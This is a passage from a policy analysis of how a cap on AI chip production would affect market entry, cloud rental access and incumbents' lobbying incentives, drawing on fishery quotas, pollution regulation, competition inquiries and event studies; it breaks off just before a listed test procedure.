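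The table tracks old chips, but incumbents can buy new ones too. If they get half of the new production, their share after four years is 67% with 50 new units a year and 86% with 10. Their record suggests they would get more than half. The five hyperscalers' share of world compute rose to 71% during 2024 and 2025, which means they acquired more than 71% of what was added. Newcomers could have bought far more in those years but did not, so the table shows the largest share that a cap would leave open to them, and they would probably take less.

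If the law allots new chips in proportion to existing holdings, new developers get none. A company with 25% of the chips gets 25% of each year's output, so its share stays at 25% for as long as the rule lasts. Incumbents together keep 100%, whether factories make 10 units a year or 50. Raising the cap gives incumbents more compute but doesn't help a company that starts with no chips, unless a holder sells or leases some to it. Policymakers who want to keep the industry open should therefore settle who receives new chips before debating how many there will be.

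### What happened under other limits on entry

Alaska's halibut and sablefish quotas are the closest parallel with good records. Until 1995, anyone with a boat and an easily obtained licence could join these fisheries. Since then, each holder has owned a percentage of the permitted catch. Regulators gave out the first shares for free, based on past catches, and anyone who came later has had to buy them.

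| | Halibut | Sablefish |
|---|---|---|
| Quota holders when first issued | 4,831 | 1,055 |
| Quota holders, end of 2024 | 2,223 | 810 |
| New entrants a year, first five years | 207 | 38 |
| New entrants a year, 2011–2015 | 49 | 17 |
| Share of quota held by new entrants, 2015 | 56% | 53% |

The counts of holders come from NOAA Fisheries' *Changes in Halibut QS Holdings between Initial Issuance and Currently Issued*, and the other figures come from the North Pacific Fishery Management Council. More than half of the places in the halibut fishery disappeared, and the number of newcomers each year fell by three quarters. The price of quota was not the only cause, since regulators also wanted a smaller fleet, permitted catches fell and fishing costs rose.

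Yet a market in grandfathered rights can pass most of them to new owners. By 2015, only about 23% of halibut quota had stayed with its first holders throughout. But newcomers didn't hold the majority until 2009, fourteen years after the quota programme began, which is twice the life of a chip. Alaska also helped newcomers with limits on how much one holder could own, small blocks of quota for beginners and a government loan programme. A chip cap without such measures would probably shut out newcomers more.

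Prices in capped fisheries give an idea of what newcomers face. *Fair Shares?* (Spiegel, Connolly and colleagues, 2026) reports a Gulf of Mexico fisherman's estimate that someone hoping to earn $150,000 a year would first have to spend $2 million on quota. This is one man's estimate, but permits in the north-eastern groundfish fishery sell for over $400,000, not including a boat.

Spiegel and colleagues also describe a 2009 government study of the surfclam and ocean quahog fisheries off the Mid-Atlantic coast. Ownership of quota was at most mildly concentrated, but a few large firms leased so much of it that fishing was highly concentrated. A regulator of AI chips would likewise have to track who uses the chips as well as who owns them.

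Trading can concentrate an industry even when the total limit stays the same. *Quota Consolidation in Norwegian Coastal Fisheries* (Abe, Nøstbakken and Wold, 2024) examines a 2004 rule that let owners of cod boats above 15 metres move quota between boats. Boats of 11 to 15 metres had to wait until 2007, so they served as the comparison group. The rule raised a boat's chance of leaving the fishery by at least 5 percentage points, and among the boats that stayed, those that already had large quotas tended to acquire more. Some boats left because the rule required an owner who moved a quota to take the old boat out of service. Chip sales carry no such requirement, so the Norwegian figure probably overstates the effect of trading alone.

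Some laws limit entry by setting stricter standards for new equipment than for old. The US Clean Air Act requires new power plants and factories to install better pollution controls than existing ones must. This is a barrier by Stigler's definition as well as Bain's, since newcomers bear a cost that incumbents do not. *The Effects of Vintage-Differentiated Environmental Regulation* (Stavins, 2005) reviews the evidence that such rules keep old plants running. One study it cites, by Nelson, Tietenberg and Donihue, found that environmental regulation raised the age of power plants by more than 22% between 1969 and 1983.

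The effect on new plants was larger. Becker and Henderson's *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries* compared US counties that met federal air standards with counties that did not, where the rules were tougher. The tougher rules cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26 to 45%. Some of the missing plants may have opened in cleaner counties instead, so the national loss was probably smaller. An international chip cap would leave developers no less regulated place to move to. The pollution rules also fell hardest on big plants, and the industries shifted towards small, single-plant firms. A chip cap would probably favour large developers instead, because the developers that need the most chips are also the ones most able to outbid everyone else.

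### How much entry there is to lose

A cap can shut out only developers that would otherwise have entered, and few would enter at the frontier even without one. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A newcomer that reached OpenAI's 2023 level two years late would have had 6% of OpenAI's compute by then.

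A cap would slow this growth for incumbents too. A start-up that managed to acquire 600,000 H100-equivalents would be much less likely to need four times as many a year later. So a cap raises the price of each chip but also limits how many a newcomer needs to keep up, and a very well-funded start-up might be better off than without a cap.

However, the clearest recent case of entry depended on plentiful new chips. xAI, now SpaceXAI, was founded in 2023 and had about 550,000 H100-equivalents in its two Memphis data centres by the end of 2025. Before SpaceX acquired it, it was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the compute it used, according to Epoch AI. If annual output had been capped at a tenth of the installed stock, those chips would have taken up a third of a year's production. This case suggests that a cap would stop some new developers, but one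 company is weak evidence of how many.

Better algorithms also help newcomers by reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. If the requirement halved every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 25,000 in two years. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been about four months behind the best closed ones since January. Many open-weight models come from Chinese companies, although China has only a small share of the world's known frontier chips. This suggests that developers with much less compute can stay close behind.

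A newcomer can stay close behind incumbents more easily than it can match them, because incumbents can use the same improved methods on more chips. A newcomer with a good model also needs chips to serve its customers, and the same issue of the *Brief* estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Algorithms that use less computing per answer would help, but a start-up with few chips would still have to turn customers away.

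The rarity of frontier entry is also weak evidence about smaller model companies, or about firms that use AI in fields such as biology and robotics. New companies of this kind never needed 600,000 chips, so the frontier's scale did not keep them out, but higher rents might. The cap's designer should count how many of these companies start and close each year before the cap takes effect, because nobody will be able to observe the ones that never start afterwards.

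## Checking whether new developers can rent what they cannot buy

OpenAI and Anthropic became two of the world's largest AI developers while renting nearly all of their chips. A newcomer that could not afford to buy chips under a cap could try to rent them too, but it would depend on cloud companies, several of which build AI models themselves. They might turn it away because they had no chips left or because they did not want to help a competitor. A regulator has to find out which, because a shortage and deliberate exclusion call for different remedies.

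### How developers rent compute

With on-demand rental, a customer pays by the hour and can stop at any time. The cloud company doesn't promise to have chips available tomorrow, so these customers are the first to go without in a shortage.

A reserved contract commits the customer to pay for a number of chips for a fixed term, whether or not it uses them, usually at a lower rate. According to *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission, Google publicly offered about 56% off some AI servers for a three-year commitment.

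The biggest developers rent very large numbers of chips on multi-year contracts. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly this way, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Customers don't have to queue for chips until these contracts end.

A start-up may not be able to sign a contract that long. Suppose it needs 1,000 chips for three months at $2.50 an hour, which costs about $5.5 million. If the cloud company insists on three years, the start-up has to commit to $65.7 million, twelve times as much. It could sublet the chips later, but only if the contract allowed it and rents stayed high enough.

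Cloud companies can also ask for payment in advance. A 25% deposit on that three-year contract would be $16.4 million, three times what the start-up needed to spend in total. During the 2023 shortage, one developer told reporters that AI servers were impossible to get without an existing contract or money up front.

Cloud credits are vouchers that a cloud company gives to promising start-ups to spend on its own services. A $100,000 credit pays for 100 chips for about seventeen days at $2.50 an hour per chip, but only about ten days at $4. A credit doesn't reserve any chips, so a start-up may not be able to use it to train a model when the cloud company has none to spare.

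The largest developers have obtained compute by taking investment from cloud companies and spending part of it on those companies' services, which FTC staff call circular spending. If a cloud company invests $1 billion and the developer agrees to spend $800 million with it, the cloud company gets most of its money back as revenue and keeps its stake in the developer. The developer gets to use chips that it could not otherwise have paid for.

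| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's spending commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion, excluding any commitment tied to Amazon's last $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

One cloud company said publicly that it decided on investments and cloud contracts separately. The internal documents suggest a closer link, since one provider listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. According to another document, the risk was small because the cloud company could rent the equipment to others or use it itself if the developer ran out of money.

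That argument would be even stronger under a cap, and it applies to start-ups too. When other customers are waiting, a cloud company can quickly replace a tenant that defaults, so it has less need to protect itself with a large deposit or a long commitment. It may still ask for them because customers have nowhere else to go, or because it worries that rents will fall, as some did in November 2026, before it finds a new tenant.

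### Who gets chips first in a shortage

The best documents on how cloud companies ration chips come from the FTC inquiry. In 2023, one provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed "bursts of GPU capacity" but could not commit to long deals. An internal document also includes a complaint that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce chips, and that this was encouraging hoarding. A customer that pays well below the market rate loses little by keeping spare chips, and it may not get them back if it gives them up.

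A cloud company can shut out start-ups without targeting them, by honouring the contracts it has already signed and giving new capacity to whoever will commit for longest. Both rules favour existing developers. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI, for example, has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

By 2026 the shortage had spread well beyond the newest chips. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, collects statements from the main suppliers:

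- Microsoft executives said in January that demand for its cloud still exceeded supply.
- Nvidia executives said in February that clouds had sold out of its previous generation, Hopper, and of much of the six-year-old Ampere generation.
- Amazon's cloud division, AWS, said in February that customers would have committed to almost all of its Trainium3 chips by the middle of the year.
- Google executives said that even its eight-year-old chips were fully in use.

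All four companies benefit when investors believe demand is strong, but rental prices rose during the same months, which supports what the companies said. A newcomer could not count on renting older chips instead, and the median on-demand price of an H200 had already risen from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025.

Small customers also paid more for flexibility, because the shortest contracts cost almost twice as much per megawatt as three-year ones. New capacity was already booked until August or September, so a start-up that raised money in April might have waited four or five months even if every supplier treated it fairly.

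Subletting gave newcomers another way to rent chips, and SpaceX's price cut in November shows how quickly access can improve, so a complaint about a refusal in March needs evidence from March. The 2026 figures also describe the whole market, whereas the internal documents about start-ups date from 2023. Together, these sources show that start-ups had few options, but not how many failed to get chips.

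### Independent clouds as an alternative

Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI, often called neoclouds, appeal to new developers because most neoclouds have no leading AI model of their own to protect. Epoch AI names CoreWeave, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda among the largest and counts at least dozens more.

However, neoclouds sell much of their capacity to the same large companies. CoreWeave supplies Meta, OpenAI and, since 2026, Anthropic. Microsoft rents chips from neoclouds and rents them out to its own customers. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, had about 850 megawatts of active data-centre capacity, less than half the 1,900 megawatts that OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

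Counting suppliers would therefore make the market look more open than it is, because a newcomer can't rent from clouds that have no chips available. A better measure is how much unbooked capacity will become available in the next six or twelve months. Under a cap, this would come mostly from expiring leases, plus whatever share of new chips the independent clouds could still obtain.

### How a cloud company could disadvantage a competitor

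Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to AI developers and also build models that compete with theirs. One of the three noted in an internal document that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, so it could lose money by helping Anthropic's competitors even if they don't compete with Amazon's own models. FTC staff warned that a cloud company with a stake in one developer might limit other developers' access for this reason, but they did not find that any had done so.

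It is easy to see when a cloud provider refuses to rent to a developer, but a deliberate delay is hard to distinguish from a shortage. Close partners have to wait too. In October 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's leaders thought Microsoft was supplying servers too slowly. A shortage is the more likely explanation, because Microsoft had told investors three months earlier that it was short of AI capacity, and it stood to gain from OpenAI's growth. The same delay would be more suspicious if Microsoft had no stake in the customer.

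A cloud company can also charge a competitor more. FTC staff found that some discounts for partners were much larger than certain advertised discounts. But they did not study other customers' privately negotiated terms, so they could not tell whether partners got better terms than an unrelated company of the same size. A price difference is harder to explain when both customers want the same number of chips for the same term, because it can't be an ordinary volume discount.

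Access to only older chips is a less obvious handicap. By Epoch AI's figures, one of Nvidia's GB200 chips does the work of about 2.5 H100s while using less than one and a half times the power of a single H100. A developer that gets only H100s therefore needs about 75% more electricity for the same computing, as well as more machines and connections between them. Even a fair price per H100 would not make up for this if the rent on a GB200 did not fully reflect that chip's advantage. A cloud company that gives its own staff the newest chips first is not necessarily trying to exclude anyone, since most companies would do the same with new equipment.

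Exclusive contracts stop a customer from renting from other providers. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and they reaffirmed the arrangement in 2023. It has since loosened, and by 2026 OpenAI was also renting from Oracle and CoreWeave. At least one partnership the FTC examined also prevented the developer from releasing a model on its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. Exclusive terms can also hurt other cloud companies, which lose the large customers that would have paid for their expansion.

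Switching cloud providers is slow even without an exclusive contract. Public changes to OpenAI's code suggest that the company was still moving to Microsoft's cloud seventeen months after agreeing to do so. Software that works directly with Amazon's Trainium chips needs rewriting before it will run on Nvidia's. Cloud companies may also charge customers egress fees to move their data out, and AI developers store a great deal of data.

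Finally, a cloud company can learn a competitor's plans, because a developer reserving chips has to reveal how many it will need and when. Cloud companies learned much more through the partnerships. One received weekly revenue trends, and at least one contract required the developer to share financial and performance data. An internal document described a partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" into the infrastructure that AI would need. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. An ordinary start-up would not hand over this much, but its orders and usage could still show when it was preparing a large training run.

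### Why cloud companies serve competitors anyway

The most obvious reason to supply computing power to a competitor is the rental income, as in SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google. Cloud companies also earn money by selling a competitor's models to their own customers. Anthropic reportedly paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025 as their share of such sales, about 8% of its revenue, on top of what it paid for compute.

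A demanding customer can also improve a cloud company's products. Anthropic helps Amazon design its Trainium chips and is by far the largest user of them outside Amazon. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Anthropic was using more than half of the Trainium2 chips deployed at the end of 2025. Amazon could not easily have replaced a customer of that size, and other developers would have had less reason to trust the chips if Anthropic had not used them.

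A cap would weaken some of these reasons. Suppose a cloud company refuses to rent 50,000 chips to a competitor at $2.50 per chip per hour. If demand is weak and the chips sit idle for three months, the company loses about $186 million, after saving $0.80 per chip per hour in running costs. If chips are so scarce that another customer takes them at once for 5 cents less per hour, it loses about $22 million over a year. Keeping the competitor out would then be profitable if it added more than that to the company's annual profit on its own models.

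Large customers would also lose some of their bargaining power. Without a cap, a commitment from Anthropic lets Amazon build a data centre it might not otherwise risk building. Under a tight cap, Amazon could not get many more chips however much Anthropic promised to spend. But Amazon would still want the income from sales of Anthropic's models and any gain on its stake, so established partners would probably keep their access. A newcomer has neither to offer, so how cloud companies have treated Anthropic is a poor guide to how they would treat a start-up.

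### What competition authorities have found

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to supply information about their partnerships. Its staff report, published a year later, uses evidence up to September 2024. It lists three concerns: access to compute and skilled workers, the cost of switching cloud providers, and cloud companies' access to sensitive information. The staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law.

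Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, took a firmer line, warning that such partnerships could "deprive startups of key AI inputs" (PYMNTS, *FTC Issues Staff Report on AI Partnerships*). Commissioner Andrew Ferguson, joined by Melissa Holyoak, agreed with the report only in part, as the title of his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025) shows. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke considered the report's significance under the Trump administration uncertain in *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025). The report remains useful as a source of internal documents, but it created no duty to serve anyone.

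The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated the whole cloud market, not only AI. Its inquiry group found that Microsoft and AWS together received up to 70% of British customers' spending on cloud services, and that technical and commercial obstacles made it hard to switch providers, according to National Technology News' *CMA finds Amazon and Microsoft harming competition in UK cloud market*. It also found that Microsoft's software licensing put AWS and Google at a disadvantage. City AM's *Big tech hits back as CMA flags ‘harmful’ cloud dominance* reports that the group thought AI had so far had a limited effect on competition between cloud providers but expected that effect to grow.

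In its final decision of July 2025, summarised on the CMA's *Cloud services market investigation* page, the group recommended that the CMA prioritise investigating whether Microsoft and AWS have "strategic market status" in cloud services. That status would let the CMA impose binding rules on how the two companies price, license and connect their products.

On 31 March 2026, the CMA's board accepted non-binding commitments from both companies on egress fees and on making their services work with others, according to Tech Policy Press. It decided not to investigate their cloud infrastructure for now, which surprised the law firm Macfarlanes (*CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions*). Instead, it announced an investigation of Microsoft's business software, to start in May 2026, partly because of the licensing problem (Computer Weekly, *CMA to launch strategic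 market status investigation into Microsoft*).

The EU has gone furthest towards binding rules. Its Digital Markets Act places duties on "gatekeepers", large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. In November 2025 the European Commission opened investigations into whether Amazon's cloud, AWS, and Microsoft's, Azure, should count as gatekeepers. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should, although neither meets the law's numerical thresholds. The Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) cites high switching costs, the two companies' lead over competitors in capacity and investment, and their AI tools and partnerships, which it found had become decisive in customers' choice of cloud.

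A final decision has taken longer than expected. Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to designate both services in November (Stan, 2026, *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*). By 6 December, two unnamed sources had told Reuters that designation would go ahead, but the Commission had not confirmed it (Pritchard, 2026, *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*). The companies would have six months to comply after designation, so the duties could not bind before June 2027.

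According to The Next Web's *The EU is about to declare AWS and Azure gatekeepers*, a designated company would have to make its services work with others and would face limits on locking customers in and on favouring its own products. Fines could reach 10% of worldwide turnover, or 20% for repeated breaches. It is unclear whether the limits on favouring its own products would stop a cloud company from giving its own AI laboratory priority access to scarce chips. A third Commission inquiry is examining whether the DMA's present duties suit cloud services.

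The British and European measures mostly make it easier for developers to leave a cloud provider. That helps when another provider has spare chips, but under a tight cap there might be no such provider. Requiring providers to offer access on regulated terms would address that problem more directly, though it raises other difficulties.

### Telling ordinary scarcity from exclusion

A similar problem arises in US export policy. Since January 2026, companies seeking to sell certain AI chips to China have had to certify that the sale will not reduce supply to American customers. For chips already in stock, IFP proposes testing whether at least one American customer would have bought them at the price offered to the Chinese buyer. This test requires private data on orders and prices, which IFP wants the government to demand from applicants.

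A regulator could check whether a start-up that a cloud company turned away would have accepted the same price and terms as another customer. If so, scarcity alone does not explain the refusal. The regulator would need the cloud company's order book, including rejected requests, and a record of the chips the company kept for itself.

Patterns across many requests are more reliable evidence of discrimination against competitors than a single dispute. Suppose a cloud company refuses 60 of 100 requests from customers that do not compete with it, and 18 of 20 from AI developers that do. If each competitor's request also had a 60% chance of refusal, the chance of the company refusing 18 or more of the 20 would be less than 1 in 250. The gap could still have an innocent cause, such as larger orders or weaker finances, so the regulator should compare requests of similar size, length and credit risk.

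No single answer to the checklist below is enough to show exclusion, and several suggest it only if the cloud company treated comparable customers differently.

| What to check | Suggests ordinary scarcity | Suggests exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Free capacity on the date of the request | Every suitable chip was in use or booked | Chips sat idle, or went to someone who asked later |
| Who got the chips instead | A customer that offered more money or a longer term | A customer that offered the same or less, or an internal project worth less than the rent |
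| Waiting time | Similar for all orders of that size | Longer for competitors |
| Deposit and minimum term | The same for customers with similar finances | Stricter for competitors, although the chips would find a new tenant within days |
| Price | Differences match volume and contract length | Competitors pay more for the same volume and length |
| Age of the chips | New chips go to the highest bidder or the earliest booking | Competitors get only old chips, even when they match other offers |
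| Freedom to rent elsewhere | No restriction, and help with moving data | Exclusive terms, or high charges for leaving |
| Use of the customer's information | Only staff who plan capacity and send bills can see it | Staff who build competing models can see it |
| Independent clouds | They are full because their customers are using the chips | They are full because a large cloud company has booked chips that it leaves idle |

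## Testing whether an incumbent gains from a cap it supports

A cap gives existing holders advantages, so they have a reason to lobby for one. Economists have studied this kind of lobbying since the 1970s, mostly in pollution control. They can explain how a company might profit from a restriction on its own industry, but have had more trouble showing that particular companies did profit, or that they supported the restriction for that reason.

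### How a restriction can pay

In 1975 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock tried to explain why governments usually limit the quantity of pollution when most economists would rather tax it. According to Yohe's *Polluters' Profits and Political Response*, their answer was that the regulated companies prefer quantity limits and have the political means to get them. *The Positive Political Economy of Instrument Choice in Environmental Policy* (Keohane, Revesz and Stavins, 1997) sets out the reasoning for an industry of identical companies that can cut pollution only by producing less.

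Suppose each factory makes 10 units at a total cost of $50, including a normal return for its investors, and sells them for $5 each. The government limits every factory to 8 units. Each factory's costs fall to $41, and the smaller supply raises the price to $7. The factory now takes in $56 and earns $15 more than a normal return. If the government instead achieves the same cut with a tax of $3 a unit, buyers still pay $7, but the factory pays $24 in tax and earns $9 less than a normal return. The owners would prefer the limit to the tax, and even to no rule, but their gain lasts only while something keeps new factories out.

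Under a chip cap, chipmakers are in the position of these factories, but a dominant chipmaker may gain little. *A Bidding Analysis of Special Interest Regulation* (Salop, Scheffman and Schwartz, 1984) shows that a rule cannot help a dominant company merely by reducing its output, because the company could already have produced less if that had been profitable. So the more control Nvidia already has over its prices, the less it stands to gain from a cap. Several evenly matched chipmakers might gain from a cap as they would from a cartel.

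Owners of installed chips benefit because a cap makes chips more expensive for their competitors. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, compare raising competitors' costs with predatory pricing, in which a company sells at a loss to drive competitors out and hopes to recover the money later. A company that raises its competitors' costs doesn't have to lose money first, and it can profit even if they stay in business. It gains if its selling price rises by more than its average cost does.

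For example, suppose a cap adds $1 an hour to the rent of a chip, and AI developers pass 60 cents of this on to customers. A developer that owns four fifths of its chips and rents the rest pays only 20 cents more per chip-hour on average, so it gains 40 cents. A developer that rents all its chips on leases that are about to expire pays the full dollar and loses 40 cents.

Salop and Scheffman's later paper with Schwartz adds that shutting out newcomers is a "better buy" than hurting established competitors. Newcomers have not yet sunk money into the industry, so they have less to lose and will spend less on fighting the rule. A regulator should therefore not read much into a lack of complaints from start-ups, since some potential entrants have not been founded yet.

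Companies that want such rules often have allies with better motives. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle describes reviewing proposed US regulations in the late 1970s and meeting industry representatives who feared he would get rid of costly rules. He compares them to the supporters of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws on principle, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because they closed legal competitors for the day. Yandle thought such alliances did best when the rule addressed a widespread public concern.

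In a campaign for a chip cap, people worried about advanced AI would be the Baptists, and owners of installed chips could be the bootleggers. Someone who only wants fewer chips has no reason to protect the owners' gains, but might agree to protect them to get the cap passed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". A regulator needs figures for a particular company to find out whether it is a bootlegger.

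### Calculating the net gain

Suppose a company owns 100,000 chips when a cap takes effect, and each rises in value by $36,500, as in the earlier worked example. Its windfall is $3.65 billion. But the company had planned to buy 300,000 more chips, each of which would have been worth $15,000 more than it cost. If the cap cancels all these purchases, the company gives up $4.5 billion and ends up $0.85 billion worse off.

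This company breaks even if the cap cancels about 243,000 of its planned purchases, or 2.4 for each chip it already has. If it had planned only to triple its chips in a year, as the world's stock did in 2025, it would gain $0.65 billion from a complete halt. If it had planned to triple them again the year after, it would lose more than $8 billion, assuming the later chips would have been equally profitable.

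The $15,000 needs as much checking as the windfall. A company that rents out standard chips has competitors who can buy the same ones, so without a cap it might expect to earn little above cost on new purchases. It would then lose almost nothing by giving them up and would gain from nearly any cap. A company that can use new chips unusually profitably has much more to lose. Similarly, Keohane and colleagues argue that companies with no plans to expand benefit most from environmental barriers to entry, since these barriers generally restrict expansion too.

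The details of the cap and of the company's contracts can change the result completely:

| Case | Installed chips | Planned chips | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap cancels all 300,000 purchases | +$3.65 billion | −$4.50 billion | −$0.85 billion |
| The company may still buy 100,000 chips at the old price | +$3.65 billion | +$0.65 billion | +$4.30 billion |
| It may still buy 100,000, but the chipmaker charges $36,500 more for each | +$3.65 billion | −$3.00 billion | +$0.65 billion |
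| All purchases cancelled, and tenants hold 40% of the installed chips at fixed rents for the rest of the chips' lives | +$2.19 billion | −$4.50 billion | −$2.31 billion |
| All purchases cancelled, but everyone expects the cap to end after three years | +$0.94 billion | −$4.50 billion | −$3.56 billion |

In the second case, the company loses $15,000 on each of 200,000 chips, but the 100,000 it can still buy are each worth an extra $36,500. A company that would lose from a complete halt therefore has a strong reason to lobby for a share of new production at the old price. The last case probably overstates the loss, because the company could make some of its purchases after three years.

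A full calculation would also include the company's stakes in chipmakers and AI developers, and any profit from weaker competition that chip rents do not already reflect. The company's plans are the hardest part to verify, since it can exaggerate them to look disinterested. Orders and building contracts it signed before anyone proposed the cap are better evidence than its forecasts.

### What share prices have shown

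Investors' reactions provide an outside check on such calculations. In an event study, economists estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, then measure how far they depart from that pattern when news about a rule arrives:

return on the share = a + b × return on the market + abnormal return

Here a is the share's usual return when the market is flat, and b is its usual response to the market. If a is zero and b is 1.2, a share that falls 4% on a day when the market falls 1% has an abnormal return of −2.8%.

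Maloney and McCormick (1982), in *A Positive Theory of Environmental Quality Regulation*, applied event studies to a rule affecting smelters and to a US standard that limited cotton dust in textile mills to protect workers' lungs. The cotton study led to a dispute. Feroz, Haag and Raab (1995), in *Economic Consequences of OSHA Cotton Dust Regulation*, report that Maloney and McCormick used monthly returns for fourteen textile companies over twelve months, around the time the standard took effect in 1980, and found positive abnormal returns, which suggested that investors expected the standard to raise profits.

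In *The Economic Consequences of the OSHA Cotton Dust Standards*, Hughes, Magat and Ricks (1986) studied daily share returns around seventeen events in the standard's history and reached the opposite conclusion. No single event had a clear effect, but together they suggested that cotton companies had lost about 23% of their market value, although the true loss could have been insignificant. They also found no advantage for larger companies. Feroz and colleagues, who used company accounts from 1974 to 1991 instead of share prices, concluded that smaller companies bore more of the cost.

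Hughes and colleagues' daily study is more convincing, because many things besides a dust standard can move the prices of fourteen textile shares over a year. But it depends on choosing the right days. If investors have expected a rule for years, its formal adoption may barely move prices.

The European carbon market provided a more sudden event. European law required power stations and factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, and governments gave out most permits for free. In late April 2006, the first figures on countries' actual emissions leaked, and the permit price fell from €28 to €14 in three days. *Profiting from Regulation* (Bushnell, Chong and Mansur, 2013) estimates that a year's permits lost €28 billion in value. Across 552 European stocks, those in carbon-intensive industries fell, even though cheaper permits lowered polluters' costs.

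The 2011 version of the paper gives abnormal returns over the three days for individual power companies:

| Company | Tonnes of CO₂ per megawatt-hour | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|
| Fortum | 0.21 | −8.8% |
| British Energy | 0.11 | −7.1% |
| EDF | 0.10 | −5.0% |
| RWE | 0.91 | −4.5% |
| Drax | 1.05 | −1.9% |
| Iberdrola | 0.35 | +1.5% |

When the permit price fell, electricity prices for future delivery fell by about 10%. A nuclear operator such as British Energy had been selling electricity at the higher price without needing permits for its reactors, so the fall cut its revenue but barely reduced its costs. Coal-burning companies such as Drax also lost revenue, but their costs fell too. Iberdrola does not fit this pattern. An owner of installed chips under a cap would be in a similar position to British Energy before the fall, because scarcity would raise the price of what it sells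 but not its running costs.

Bushnell and colleagues found no clear link between a company's abnormal return and its surplus or shortage of permits, perhaps because investors did not know which companies had a surplus. Investors in AI companies would have similar trouble, since public data on chip holdings are incomplete. Bushnell and colleagues also caution that the carbon market was new and that other news in the same three days could have affected the shares.

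Event studies would work better for chip owners whose windfall is large relative to their value. A windfall of $3.65 billion is 7% of the value of a chip-rental company worth $50 billion, but less than 0.2% of the value of a technology company worth $2 trillion. A price change that small would be hard to distinguish from ordinary daily movements.

### DuPont and the limits on CFCs

Event studies measure whether investors expect a company to gain, but they don't show whether the company lobbied because of that gain. Keohane and colleagues found almost no direct tests of whether companies spend more on lobbying when they have more at stake, which is why much of the evidence on motives comes from individual cases.

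The best-known case is DuPont, one of the largest producers of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-damaging chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans. DuPont backed international limits on CFCs in 1986, a year before governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, and announced in March 1988 that it would phase out its own production.

Profit is one explanation for why DuPont and Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries supported a ban on CFCs. Keohane and colleagues cite Oye and Maxwell, who concluded that the two companies did so largely because they were best placed to develop substitutes. They also cite Hahn and McGartland's study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency put the Montreal Protocol into effect. DuPont wanted the agency to give existing producers tradeable permits for free. It opposed an auction, which would have taken some of the producers' gain from scarcity, as a US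 tax on CFCs later did.

DuPont's position on permits shows that it wanted to keep the gain once there was a limit, but not that the gain was why it accepted one. A company convinced by the science would also prefer to get its permits for free.

The science may well have convinced DuPont's managers. The 1988 announcement came days after a NASA-organised panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning. But stronger evidence also made strict limits more likely, which increased the value of substitutes, so the timing fits the profit explanation too.

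DuPont may also have feared that courts might one day hold CFC producers responsible for skin cancers, a risk that rose as the evidence grew. A company worried mainly about liability would want to stop its own sales whatever its competitors did, while one hoping to sell substitutes would want the law to bind every producer, since customers could otherwise keep buying cheap CFCs elsewhere. DuPont supported international limits and also promised to end its own production, which fits either motive. Profit explains DuPont's preference for free permits better than it explains why the company came to support limits.

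Evidence from other industries is mixed on how well profit predicts political positions. When the US government reduced lead in gasoline in the 1980s, companies with large refineries, which could remove lead cheaply, supported tradeable permits, while those with small refineries opposed them. But Leone and Jackson, whom Keohane and colleagues also cite, found that legislators with a paper producer in their district voted against water-pollution controls even when the controls would have given that producer an advantage over its competitors.

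### What a profitable position proves

If a company would gain from a cap, its support is weak evidence of its motives, because a cynical company would support the cap too. Suppose half of all companies sincerely worry about AI risks, and 80% of these support a cap. If 80% of the cynical companies also support it, a supporter still has a 50% chance of being sincere. If the cap would cost the companies money and only 10% of the cynical ones support it, the chance rises to 89%. Even then, a company that expects the proposal to fail can support it without expecting to lose money.

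A cap can be a good idea even if a supporter is self-interested. Salop and colleagues point out that the same rule can benefit consumers and raise some producers' profits. If a rule could not plausibly have raised anyone's profits, they would reject profit-seeking as an explanation for it, but this would not prove that the rule served the public.

The merits of the cotton-dust standard, for example, depend on its effects on health and its costs. Viscusi (1984), in *Cotton dust regulation*, found that it improved workers' health as expected and cost much less than forecast, though still far more than estimates of what the improvement was worth. That assessment would be the same whether textile companies' share prices had risen or fallen. Likewise, a chipmaker that opposes a cap and would lose sales under it may still be right about the harm the cap would do.

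### A test procedure

A regulator can apply the following steps to an AI company's public statements as well as to its private lobbying.

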